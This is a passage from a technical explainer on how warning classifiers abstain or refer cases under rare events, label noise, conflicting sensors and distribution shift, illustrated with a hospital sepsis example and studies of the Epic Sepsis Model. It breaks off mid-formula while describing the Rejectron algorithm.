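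Researchers have also pooled data across classes. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) groups similar classes and gives each group a shared cut-off. Classes with too few examples to be grouped get the cut-off for all cases, which is the one that fails for rare events. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) predicts a cut-off even for classes with no held-out examples, by learning from other classes how the cut-off depends on the classifier's internal weights. On 300 such classes of photographs, the share of images in the worst class that kept their true label rose by 5.8 percentage points, 42% of the gain possible if the answers were known. The method guarantees only the overall error rate, and it has to learn from at least 11 other labelled classes, while a classifier that separates sepsis from everything else has only one other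 class.

Near misses are a third source, such as patients with a serious infection who recovered before it became sepsis. Using them assumes that real events score at least as high as near misses. This is weaker than exchangeability and often plausible, since a worse illness should usually produce stronger signs. It fails for a septic patient whose temperature falls when most patients have a fever. Near misses also tend to score low, so a lower edge that keeps nearly all of them may mean referring many healthy patients.

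*Reaching the Tail* (Aadithiyan, 2026) offers some evidence that difficult ordinary cases can help. Aadithiyan forecasts the probability of a recession in the United States, with a range around each forecast that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Six months ahead, ranges calibrated on the latest 254 months contained it 67.8% of the time. Calibrating separately for recession months lowered this to 61.0%. Calibrating on the months with the most extreme forecast errors raised it to 81.4%, but made the ranges three times as wide. In random samples of 254 months, the spread of the errors explained up to 85% of the variation in results, while the number of recession months explained 2%. The test covered only 65 months, two of them in recession. The improvement also has no guarantee, because calibration months chosen for their errors are not exchangeable with future months.

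### When no event has ever been recorded

A system that warns of nuclear missile attack has no real attacks in its records. When n is zero, 1/(n + 1) is 100%, so nothing can be guaranteed about misses. A class-conditional method would always keep the label "event", so the classifier could never answer "no alarm" and a person would have to examine every case that did not raise an alarm.

The operator can still guarantee roughly how many ordinary cases will be flagged. With a cut-off set on non-events alone, the system could flag anything stranger than 99.9% of them, which would produce about 100 flags in 100,000 ordinary cases. This limits the reviewers' workload, but the operator must rely on physics, test launches and simulations to judge whether a real attack would be flagged. A long record without events does not show this. If 100,000 independent cases contain no event, the base rate is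 probably below 0.003%, but a system that flagged only faulty sensors could have the same record.

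## What do wrong labels and contradictory inputs do to its confidence?

A count of recorded events is useful only if the records are right, and when events are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false positive labels than true ones. Suppose the hospital's staff mislabel a random 1% of patients. One of the 100 patients with sepsis gets the label "no sepsis", and 999 of the 99,900 others get the label "sepsis". Only 99 of the 1,098 "sepsis" labels, or 9%, are then correct. If half of all patients had sepsis, 99% of the "sepsis" labels would be correct at the same error rate.

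Such labels also spoil testing. Measured against these records, a perfect classifier would seem to catch 99 of 1,098 events, a sensitivity of 9%.

### What the classifier learns instead

Let a be the share of events that carry the label "no event", and b the share of non-events that carry the label "event". For a patient whose true event probability is p, a classifier that fits the labels perfectly learns

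q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

This formula comes from *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016), which also allows a and b to vary from case to case. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the version with constant rates for one family of training objectives.

| True probability | Learned, with 1% of all labels flipped | Learned, with 20% of events unrecorded |
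|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.08% |
| 1.96% | 2.92% | 1.57% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 95% | 94.1% | 76% |

With 1% of labels flipped, no score is below 1%. A review band that starts at 0.1% would then make the classifier refer or raise an alarm for all 100,000 patients. Unrecorded events distort the scores much less. If 20% are missing, the band in effect starts at a true risk of 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

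When both classes have the same flip rate, the 50% threshold does not move, so theory about overall accuracy can seem reassuring. Menon and colleagues show that a threshold t on the true probability becomes t + f(1 − 2t) on the learned one, where f is the flip rate. Adjusting any other threshold therefore requires knowing f. At an assumed flip rate of 1%, the hospital's lower edge moves from 0.1% to 1.098%. If the true rate is 1.1%, every score is above that edge and the hospital still refers everyone. If it is 0.9%, the edge corresponds to a true probability of 0.2%, twice the intended value.

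Constant flip rates change the scores but not their order. This may partly explain why Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, found calibration more vulnerable to label noise than training. But if flip rates vary, the order can change too. Suppose one ward wrongly labels 2% of its healthy patients as septic and another makes no mistakes. A healthy patient in the first ward then scores 2% and ranks above a patient in the second whose real risk is 1.5%. Menon and colleagues prove that some uneven noise leaves the order unchanged, such as when annotators make most mistakes on cases whose real risk is nearest 50%.

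### Estimating the flip rates

Abstention can help measure label noise. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) train a selector for each class that accepts only the cases most likely to belong to that class, then count the labels among the accepted cases. If 50,000 patients who are almost certainly healthy include 500 labelled as septic, b is about 1%.

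With two classes, their bound on the error of such an estimate is

error ≤ 2(R + ε) / (1 − a − b) + √(2 log(2/δ) / n)

Here R is the lowest share of wrong-class cases that any selector could achieve while accepting enough cases, and ε is how far the trained selector falls short of that. The number of accepted cases is n, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 50,000 patients and a δ of 5%, the second term is 1.2 percentage points, which is more than b. The usual sampling error is only about 0.04 points, just small enough to correct the hospital's lower edge.

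The same method fails for the share of events that went unrecorded (a), because it requires a group of patients nearly all of whom have sepsis. Even among the 5,075 patients who raised an alarm under the original threshold, only 1.6% had sepsis. The method also assumes that flip rates depend only on the true class, but in warning systems they often depend on what the classifier did.

### When alarms shape the labels

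Some label noise comes from how the event is defined. Sepsis has no single decisive test, and as Penso notes, doctors can disagree about the same medical image, while software that extracts diagnoses from written reports adds its own errors. Suppose a strict definition of sepsis covers 100 patients and a looser one covers those and 200 more. If a classifier trained on the looser definition is perfectly calibrated for it, its scores will average three times what they should be under the strict one. The disputed labels belong mostly to borderline patients, so the noise is not random.

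Other errors arise because people check outcomes only after an alarm. With the original threshold, the hospital would find 80 septic patients among the 5,075 alarms and record the 20 missed patients as healthy, so the classifier would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. In the formula, a is 0 above the alarm threshold and 100% below it, so a classifier retrained on these records would assign a zero probability of sepsis to patients like the 20 it missed.

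Referral reduces this problem because the reviewer labels patients whom nobody would otherwise have checked. To learn about the rest, the hospital has to examine some of the patients whom the classifier cleared. With 20 missed events among 94,925 such patients, it would need a random sample of about 13,200 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An alarm can also prevent the event it warned of. If early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the patients who would otherwise have developed it, the alarms for that half look false. Patients with an untreated risk of 3% then appear to have a risk of 1.5%, which is below the 1.96% at which a hospital without reviewers should start to raise alarms. A classifier retrained on these records would no longer raise the alarms that led to treatment. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened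 without it.

### Learning to abstain where labels are unreliable

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, trained a network with an "abstain" class, using the loss

L = (1 − p₀) · log((1 − p₀) / p_y) + α · log(1 / (1 − p₀))

where p₀ is the output for "abstain", p_y is the output for the labelled class and α sets the price of abstaining. As in self-adaptive training, labels that the network keeps failing to predict push weight to "abstain".

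In one experiment, a smudge was added to 10% of 5,000 training photographs, and those photographs were given random labels. The network learned to abstain on most smudged test photographs and on few others. In another, the labels of all the monkeys in the training set were randomized, and the network abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set. An ordinary network gave many of the monkeys confident answers, most of them wrong, so a threshold on its confidence would not have caught those errors.

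Random label errors with no visible pattern are harder to handle. With enough training, the network memorized the random labels and stopped abstaining. Thulasidasan and colleagues show that with a fixed α, the abstention rate eventually goes to either zero or 100%. If training stops early, the network can still be used to clean the data. The researchers decided when to stop using a validation set they assumed was correctly labelled. With 20% of labels randomized in CIFAR-10, the network removed 24% of the images and left about 1% noise in the rest. A second network trained on the cleaned data was 92.9% accurate, compared with 88.9% without cleaning.

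At the hospital, this kind of cleaning might discard the 99 real events along with the 999 errors. Most real events have low scores, so the network would disagree with nearly all of the 1,098 positive labels.

In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated unrecorded events by changing 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative in five clinical datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives. On lung-cancer data with 40% of positive labels changed, a standard correction reduced a simple model's error rate from 43.0% to 31.1%. But for 19.7% of patients, with or without the correction, the noisy labels misrepresented whether the model had made a mistake.

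Their own method uses the flip rates to generate many plausible versions of the true labels and trains a model on each. It then abstains on patients for whom the models' predictions often disagree with the plausible labels. They compared this with abstention based on predicted probability, using data about patients at risk of shock with 20% of positive labels changed. When both methods abstained on 40% of patients, theirs reduced the error rate among the answered cases by 6.6%.

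The method requires correct flip rates, and it works less well when events are rare. If the hospital's records omit 20 of the 100 events and only the overall flip rates are known, each plausible version turns about 20 of the 99,920 negative labels into events. On average, only 0.004 of those 20 would be patients whose sepsis went unrecorded.

Label noise can also make a classifier worse at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, trained a conformal classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and tested it on all ten digits, wanting it to reject 6 to 9 as unfamiliar. As the share of randomized training labels rose from zero to 10%, the rejection rate for those digits dropped sharply. The label sets for familiar digits still included the true label about as often as guaranteed, so an operator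 who checked only that guarantee would not have noticed the problem. The rejection rate recovered at higher noise levels.

### Conformal thresholds set on wrong labels

Random label errors often make conformal prediction too cautious. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) set a threshold using labels from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. The prediction sets were meant to include the true label for 90% of images, but included it for about 93%. The wrong labels made the held-out images look more unusual than they were, which loosened the threshold.

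Einbinder and colleagues conclude that users can generally apply the method safely to noisy labels, but one of their exceptions matters for warning systems. In a simulation with ten classes, they gave cases in the rarest class the label of the most common one, and the method then kept the true label less often than the target required. They note that this kind of error is not uncommon in medicine, where annotators may mistake an abnormal case for a normal one.

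Too much caution can be just as damaging. Suppose the hospital uses its 1,098 positive labels to set a separate cut-off for events, with a 10% cap on misses. The cut-off must keep 990 of the labelled patients, so at least 891 of the 999 mislabelled ones keep the label "event". Since the mislabelled patients are a random sample of healthy patients, about 89% of all healthy patients would also keep the label "event", and the classifier could answer "no alarm" for only about 11% of them.

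Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, show how to correct such a cut-off when the noise rates are known. Let m be the share of positive labels that are real. For a given cut-off, let F be the share of real events that keep the label "event", F* the share of patients labelled as events that do, and G the share of non-events that do. Then

F* = mF + (1 − m)G, and so F = [F* − (1 − m)G] / m

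The hospital's m is 0.09, so dividing by it multiplies sampling errors in F* by about 11. Sesia and colleagues add a safety margin for sampling error. With 1,098 positive labels, their formula would give a margin of more than 125 percentage points, so the classifier could never rule out an event. Reducing the margin to five points would take about a million positive labels. Their less cautious version would return the hospital to the uncorrected cut-off.

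Corrections work better when classes are common. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) tested a correction on Californian survey data with 20% of labels contaminated. The correction reduced the share of cases whose prediction set included the true label from 93.1% to 90.7%, and the average number of labels per set from 1.54 to 1.47. The method of Sesia and colleagues improved the result for the worst-off class at all three noise levels tested. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the correct threshold from noisy data, but only if the noise level is known and, for a given true class, does not depend on the input.

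Some systems update the cut-off after every case:

new cut-off = old cut-off + η(e − α)

where e is 1 if the classifier ruled out the true label and 0 otherwise, α is the permitted error rate and η is the step size. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, examine what happens when some reports of e are wrong. With an α of 10%, random mistakes in 5% of reports would lead to a true error rate of about 5.6%. With mistakes in 10% of reports, the classifier would eventually stop ruling out any labels. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) corrects the updates when the labels themselves are wrong at a known, uniform rate.

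Feedback that arrives only after alarms and referrals causes the opposite problem. Every recorded event is then one that the classifier did not rule out, so e is always 0. If the system uses these records to update its cut-off for events, each recorded event raises the lower edge of the review band, and nothing lowers it.

### Conflict and ignorance can produce the same score

Inputs may contradict one another even when all the labels are correct. Suppose that two independent instruments monitor a patient. One reading is ten times as likely if the patient has sepsis, and the other is ten times as likely if the patient does not. By Bayes' rule,

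odds of sepsis = prior odds × 10 × 1/10 = prior odds

The score is 0.1%, the same as the base rate. It would also be 0.1% if both instruments were broken and returned nothing, so we cannot tell from a single probability whether the evidence conflicts or is missing.

If the instruments are as reliable as the calculation assumes, the two patients have the same risk and the cost rule correctly treats them alike. But strong disagreement between the instruments is also a reason to doubt them. Suppose each instrument outputs only "yes" or "no" and has a 1% chance of being broken, in which case its output is random.

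| Strength of each answer as evidence | How often two working instruments disagree | Share of disagreements that involve a broken one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 17% | 6% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.2% | 84% |

It is normal for the two readings to disagree slightly, but strong disagreement usually means somebody should check the equipment. The system can act on this only if it compares the readings before combining them.

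Agreement between inputs can also mislead a classifier. Two independent readings that each favour sepsis by 10 to 1 raise its probability from 0.1% to 9.1%. If the second repeats the first because both come from the same faulty blood sample, the evidence is still at most 10 to 1 and the probability at most 1%. When Lechuga López and colleagues combined hospital records with X-rays, they found that adding a source does not guarantee better abstention.

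### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's patient

In the 1960s, the statistician Arthur Dempster proposed a way to combine evidence that keeps ignorance separate from support for a particular answer. Each source divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers, and can also assign weight to "unknown", meaning any of them. To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies every weight from one by every weight from the other. Each product goes to the answers that both weights allow. The products of weights with no answer in common add up to the conflict, κ. The rule discards these products and divides the rest by 1 − κ so that they add up to 1.

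If one sensor gives 0.9 to "event" and 0.1 to "unknown", and another gives 0.9 to "no event" and 0.1 to "unknown", their conflict is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| Answer | Weight before division | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 47.4% |
| No event | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 47.4% |
| Unknown | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 5.3% |

The rule does distinguish ignorance from conflict, since two sensors with no evidence would leave all the weight on "unknown". But here the final weight on "unknown" is lower than either sensor reported, even though they contradict each other. The conflict shows up in κ, so users won't see it if the system reports only the final weights.

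In 1979, Lotfi Zadeh gave a counterexample to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour, and the other gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, and the product of their weights for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides by the remaining 0.0001, so the tumour gets a weight of 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

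The result follows from treating each doctor's zeros as certain. If the first doctor rules out concussion, the second rules out meningitis and neither can be wrong, only the tumour remains. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same answer. If each doctor instead has a 1% chance of being unreliable, and we move 1% of each one's weight to "unknown", meningitis and concussion get about 49% each and the tumour about 1.5%. A system that combines sensors should therefore allow for faults in each of them and refer cases in which κ is high.

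### Networks that report their evidence

Evidential deep learning trains a network to report how much evidence it has. For each of K classes, it returns an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. With S as the total evidence plus K, the belief in class k and the uncertainty are

bₖ = eₖ / S and u = K / S

*Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2025) explains that the beliefs and the uncertainty, u, add up to 100%. With no evidence, u is 100%. With two classes and 18 units of evidence for "event", the belief in "event" is 90% and u is 10%, the same weights as the first sensor in the example. In the basic version, a network with no evidence gives each class an equal probability. For sepsis, it should return the base rate of 0.1% instead.

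This uncertainty does not measure conflict in the evidence. With 36 units of evidence, u is 2/38, or 5.3%, whether the units are split evenly between "event" and "no event" or all support "event". A system that abstains only when u is high would not abstain in either case. *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026) criticizes evidential methods for this, because their uncertainty depends mainly on the total evidence and the number of classes. Its alternative scores each class separately and calculates the uncertainty from how those scores compare.

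In multi-view classification, the system computes separate beliefs and uncertainty for each source of input, such as a camera or a microphone, and then combines them. Several methods use Dempster's rule to give uncertain sources less weight, but a source that is confidently wrong keeps its full weight. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) criticizes existing evidential methods for assuming that another confident source always lowers the overall uncertainty. This is why "unknown" fell from 10% to 5.3% in the two-sensor example.

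Researchers also dispute whether u measures what the network does not know. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to users' clicks on ranked results, cites proofs that the usual training losses are lowest when the network puts all its belief on a single probability. A perfectly trained network would therefore report no uncertainty about that probability, however little data it had seen. In practice, early stopping and an added penalty prevent this collapse, so u depends partly on those choices. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) found errors in some of the proofs in an early critique, though its title also questions the method.

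*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concludes that u, the uncertainty these methods produce, is relative rather than absolute. A hospital could therefore use u to rank patients for review, but a value of 30% has no fixed meaning. To choose a threshold, the hospital would have to check how often the classifier is wrong at each level of u.

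### Errors that leave a trace

A classifier can learn to detect unreliable labels if something in its inputs marks them, as the smudge did. The hospital can add the ward, the definition of sepsis in use and any treatment given to the inputs. A network could then learn that one ward's labels are unpredictable and abstain there. For conflicting sensors, engineers can create training examples by replacing one sensor's readings with another patient's. The network would learn to detect such mismatches, though perhaps not the faults that real sensors develop.

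More training on the same records won't show which labels were flipped at random, which cleared patients had sepsis or when a shared fault misled both sensors. Finding these errors requires new evidence, such as a sensor that fails in different ways or a second opinion on the label. If a second person independently rechecked the 1,098 positive labels with the same 1% error rate, about 98 real events and 10 false ones would remain. The share of positive labels that are real would rise from 9% to 91%.

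## What happens when conditions change?

A classifier's scores and thresholds come from past cases, so they can fail when new cases differ, as can the guarantees of conformal prediction. The type of change determines how badly the scores fail and whether they can be repaired.

### Three kinds of shift

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the inputs (covariate shift) | How common each set of readings is | The risk of sepsis for given readings | The hospital opens a ward for elderly patients |
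| In the base rate (label shift) | How common sepsis is | The readings typical of septic and of healthy patients | The same infections become three times as common |
| In what the inputs mean (concept shift) | The risk of sepsis for given readings | How common each set of readings is | The hospital adopts a broader definition of sepsis |

If only the inputs shift, a classifier that gave the right score to every possible patient will still do so, and only the number of alarms and referrals will change. But a classifier learns little about patients who were rare in its training data, so its scores for them may be badly wrong. If only the base rate shifts, all the scores are wrong by a predictable amount. If what the inputs mean changes, the scores can be wrong by any amount, even though the patients look the same as before.

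Real changes often combine all three. When COVID-19 reached hospitals, the mix of patients changed, serious infections became more common, and signs that used to suggest a bacterial infection could now come from a virus.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Let π be the base rate in the training data and π′ the new one. If nothing else has changed, a score s should become

s′ = s(π′/π) / [s(π′/π) + (1 − s)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

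Suppose a model trained at a sepsis base rate of 1% gives a patient a score of 10%, and the base rate has since risen to 3%. The correction multiplies the 10% probability of sepsis by 3/1, which gives 0.3, and the 90% probability of no sepsis by 0.97/0.99, which gives 0.88. The corrected score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.88), or about 25%. The patient's readings provide the same evidence as before, but the score rises because sepsis is now more common.

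If the base rate at the hospital rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, a patient with an old score of 0.1% would have a real risk of 0.3%. If the hospital kept its referral threshold at 0.1% without correcting the scores, patients with real risks between 0.1% and 0.3% would get "no alarm", although reviewing them would be worthwhile. Like other forms of recalibration, the correction does not change which patients score highest.

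The hospital also has to estimate the new base rate, and the estimate is rough when the event is rare. A count of 30 events has a standard error of about 18%, and when a score is low, an error in the base rate causes nearly the same percentage error in the adjusted score.

Applying the correction to the wrong kind of shift does harm. Suppose the base rate rose from 1% to 3% because the hospital admitted more elderly patients, and age is one of the model's inputs. A patient scored at 10% still has a 10% risk, and raising the score to 25% would count age twice. The hospital has to check outcomes to tell the two kinds of shift apart. If one in ten of the patients scored at 10% still develops sepsis, the scores need no correction.

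### Sepsis alerts as COVID-19 arrived

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
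|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| +2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| +3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| +5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

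The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The 410 extra alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients in worse condition.

With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, a higher base rate alone could explain those alerts only if sepsis had gone from under 5% of patients to about 26%. When only the base rate changes, the share of patients with an alert rises by the increase in the base rate times the difference between the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. An increase in sepsis that large is possible, since more than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. But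 a change in the mix of patients' readings is at least as plausible an explanation.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so these counts do not show how many of the alerts were false. Suppose that a tenth of the original 953 alerts were real and that these real alerts continued. The positive predictive value would then have risen to 37% if all 410 extra alerts were real, or fallen to 7% if none were. Doctors could have told these extremes apart by checking about 50 alerts against a fixed definition of sepsis.

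Even accurate alerts might not have helped much. Wong and colleagues point out that alerts are disruptive when staff are scarce, and that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections.

### From one hospital to another and from year to year

Conditions also change when another hospital installs a classifier. To allow for this, each health system can tune the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) reported on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, all of which had tuned the model. To compare the systems, the researchers chose a threshold for each one at which the model caught 60% of the septic patients.

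| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

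The new version did better than the first in every system, but the same score meant different things in different places. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients.

Base rates explain only part of the variation. They explain why MetroHealth had a lower positive predictive value than Oregon despite having the highest AUC. At Oregon's base rate, MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 51%. But a change in base rate alone would leave the AUC unchanged, and the AUC differed between systems. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis that began outside the hospital more easily than sepsis that develops during a stay. At Michigan, 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory. Michigan and Oregon also treat more complicated patients.

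The last row of the table comes from a form of abstention. On the developer's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were unreliable. They then excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. If these patients counted as misses, the sensitivity at Michigan would be 42% instead of 60%. Counting them as misses may be too harsh, since a prediction could have given little warning of sepsis within an hour of arrival. Still, a hospital that relies on the 60% figure needs some other way to find these patients.

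Performance can also decline within one hospital. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients from the same Boston hospital up to 2019. For sepsis, the AUC fell by as much as 0.090. Among 100 typical patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the old model would miss one more case than it did among patients from 2008 to 2010. The base rate fell only from 12.7% to 10.6%, which hardly explains the decline.

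Guo and colleagues then trained models on data up to 2016 and tried several methods designed to withstand shift. Some looked for patterns that were stable over time, and others also used unlabelled data from up to 1,500 patients in the new period. None consistently did better than ordinary training on the same years. Models trained on newer data, from 2017 to 2019, did best for most outcomes.

### Does abstention catch the new errors?

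In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) propose "generalized selective classification", in which a system should abstain wherever its answer is likely to be wrong, whether because of an ordinary error, a changed input or a class that was absent from training. They argue against using unfamiliarity as the target for abstention, because even a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would keep the classifier's errors on familiar cases and discard its correct answers on unfamiliar ones.

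Their selector uses the margin, the difference between the two highest logits. Unlike the highest class probability, the margin ranks cases in the same order regardless of the overall scale of the logits. They tested it on EVA, an image classifier with 1,000 classes and an accuracy of 88.8% on ordinary photographs. The test sets combined 50,000 ordinary photographs with distorted versions of them, photographs of unknown classes, or both. The table gives the selective risk averaged over all coverages up to 10%, so it includes only the answers each method ranks as most reliable. The nearest-neighbour method ranks cases higher when they lie close to known examples.

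| Test images | Highest class probability | Margin | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary and distorted | 4.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary and unknown classes | 13.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| All three | 5.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

These gains are large but depend on the task. On wildlife photographs from new locations, the same measure was 1.8% for the margin and 1.4% for the highest class probability. On product reviews by new customers, the two were almost equal, while the nearest-neighbour method had a selective risk of 16%.

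With only two classes, the margin has no advantage over the highest class probability. That probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, so both rank every case in the same order. A sepsis classifier that outputs "event" or "no event" would abstain on the same patients with either score. Liang and colleagues also leave open how to set a threshold when conditions have changed.

### Comparing a case with past successes and failures

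Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right about a case and that it is wrong. Among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, the one that accepts the fewest wrong answers uses the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c(x) is how common inputs like x are among the cases the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) is how common they are among those it gets wrong. The system answers when the ratio is above a threshold.

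Nobody knows these two densities, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from distances. Their method Δ-KNN divides the labelled training cases into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. For a new case, let uᵢ be the distance to the i-th nearest case in the first group and vᵢ the distance to the i-th nearest in the second. The score is

(1/k) Σᵢ log(vᵢ / uᵢ)

which is high when the new case lies closer to past successes than to past failures. An ordinary nearest-neighbour detector measures only how far the case is from the training data.

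Tests of the method used ordinary photographs mixed with drawings, sketches, distorted images and other variants of the same classes. The classifiers included CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions, and EVA. The table gives the selective risk averaged over all coverages.

| Selector | CLIP, average of 7 image tests | EVA, average of 4 image tests | Product reviews with new customers |
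|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 8.4% | 5.4% | 13.9% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 9.8% | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| Margin | 5.7% | 4.1% | 14.1% |
| Δ-KNN | 5.9% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Δ-KNN and margin combined | 5.0% | 4.0% | 13.8% |

Comparing successes with failures worked much better than measuring distance alone, but it outperformed the margin only when the two were combined. On the reviews, even the combination gained only 0.1 percentage points over the highest class probability.

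Two features of the method limit its use for rare warnings. Heng and Soh found that k works best between 25 and 50, but the hospital's original classifier missed only 20 events. Its other 4,995 errors were false alarms, so these would make up nearly all the "failures" near a new case, and the score would contain almost no information about misses.

The other limit is that the log ratio alone cannot identify very unfamiliar cases. The lemma applies to the cases the system will meet, but the estimates come from training data. If a broken sensor's readings lie 100 units from the nearest success and 101 from the nearest failure, the log ratio is about 0.01. A familiar patient halfway between the two groups would get nearly the same score.

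### What a distance measure costs in ordinary conditions

Adding a distance measure to a selector can also make it worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and compared several ways to rank its answers. One method combined the highest class probability, the entropy and the distance to the centre of the predicted class. Each method also needed a threshold that guaranteed a selective risk of at most 5%, set using 250 to 1,000 labelled images.

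| | Entropy | Distance | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for separating wrong answers from right ones | 0.923 | 0.822 | 0.881 |
| Errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| Guaranteed coverage with 250 images | 71% | none | none |
| Guaranteed coverage with 1,000 images | 85% | 62% | 81% |

Despite its name, the November 2026 study ShiftGuard tested only ordinary images, with one training run and a simple distance measure. It therefore suggests that using distance may worsen results on ordinary images, but doesn't test whether it helps when conditions change. Liang and colleagues tested EVA both on ordinary photographs and with unknown classes mixed in. On ordinary photographs, the nearest-neighbour method had a selective risk of 4.6%, averaged over all coverages, compared with 3.4% for the highest class probability. With unknown classes mixed in, the nearest-neighbour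 method had the lower risk, at 10.8% compared with 12.6%.

A warning system could partly avoid this problem by keeping the distance check separate, referring only the few cases that are extremely far from the training data and ranking the rest by their scores. Such a check will still miss some unfamiliar inputs. In the 2024 benchmark of 18 abstention methods, none rejected every random image on all datasets. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific weakness, based on 11,355 images with foreign marks labelled by colour. When a mark was hard to detect, detectors usually did worse if it did not resemble the part of the image that the classifier relies on. The result held when the researchers swapped the colours artificially.

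### Guarantees under any change in the inputs

In theory, abstention can protect against any change in the inputs, even one an adversary chooses. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) calls its framework PQ learning, after the training population P and the new population Q. The learner receives n labelled cases from P and n unlabelled cases from Q. It must abstain rarely on cases from P and give few wrong answers on cases from Q.

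The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on the labelled cases. It then looks for another classifier that agrees with h on the labelled cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share of the new cases.

The true rule is one of the possible rivals, so if h were still wrong on many of the new cases it answers, the search could find the true rule and would not have stopped. The rivals all agree with h on the training data, so they rarely disagree with it on further cases from P, and the system seldom abstains in ordinary conditions.

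With a probability of at least 1 − δ, Rejectron abstains on at most a share ε of cases from P and answers wrongly on at most 2ε of cases from Q, where

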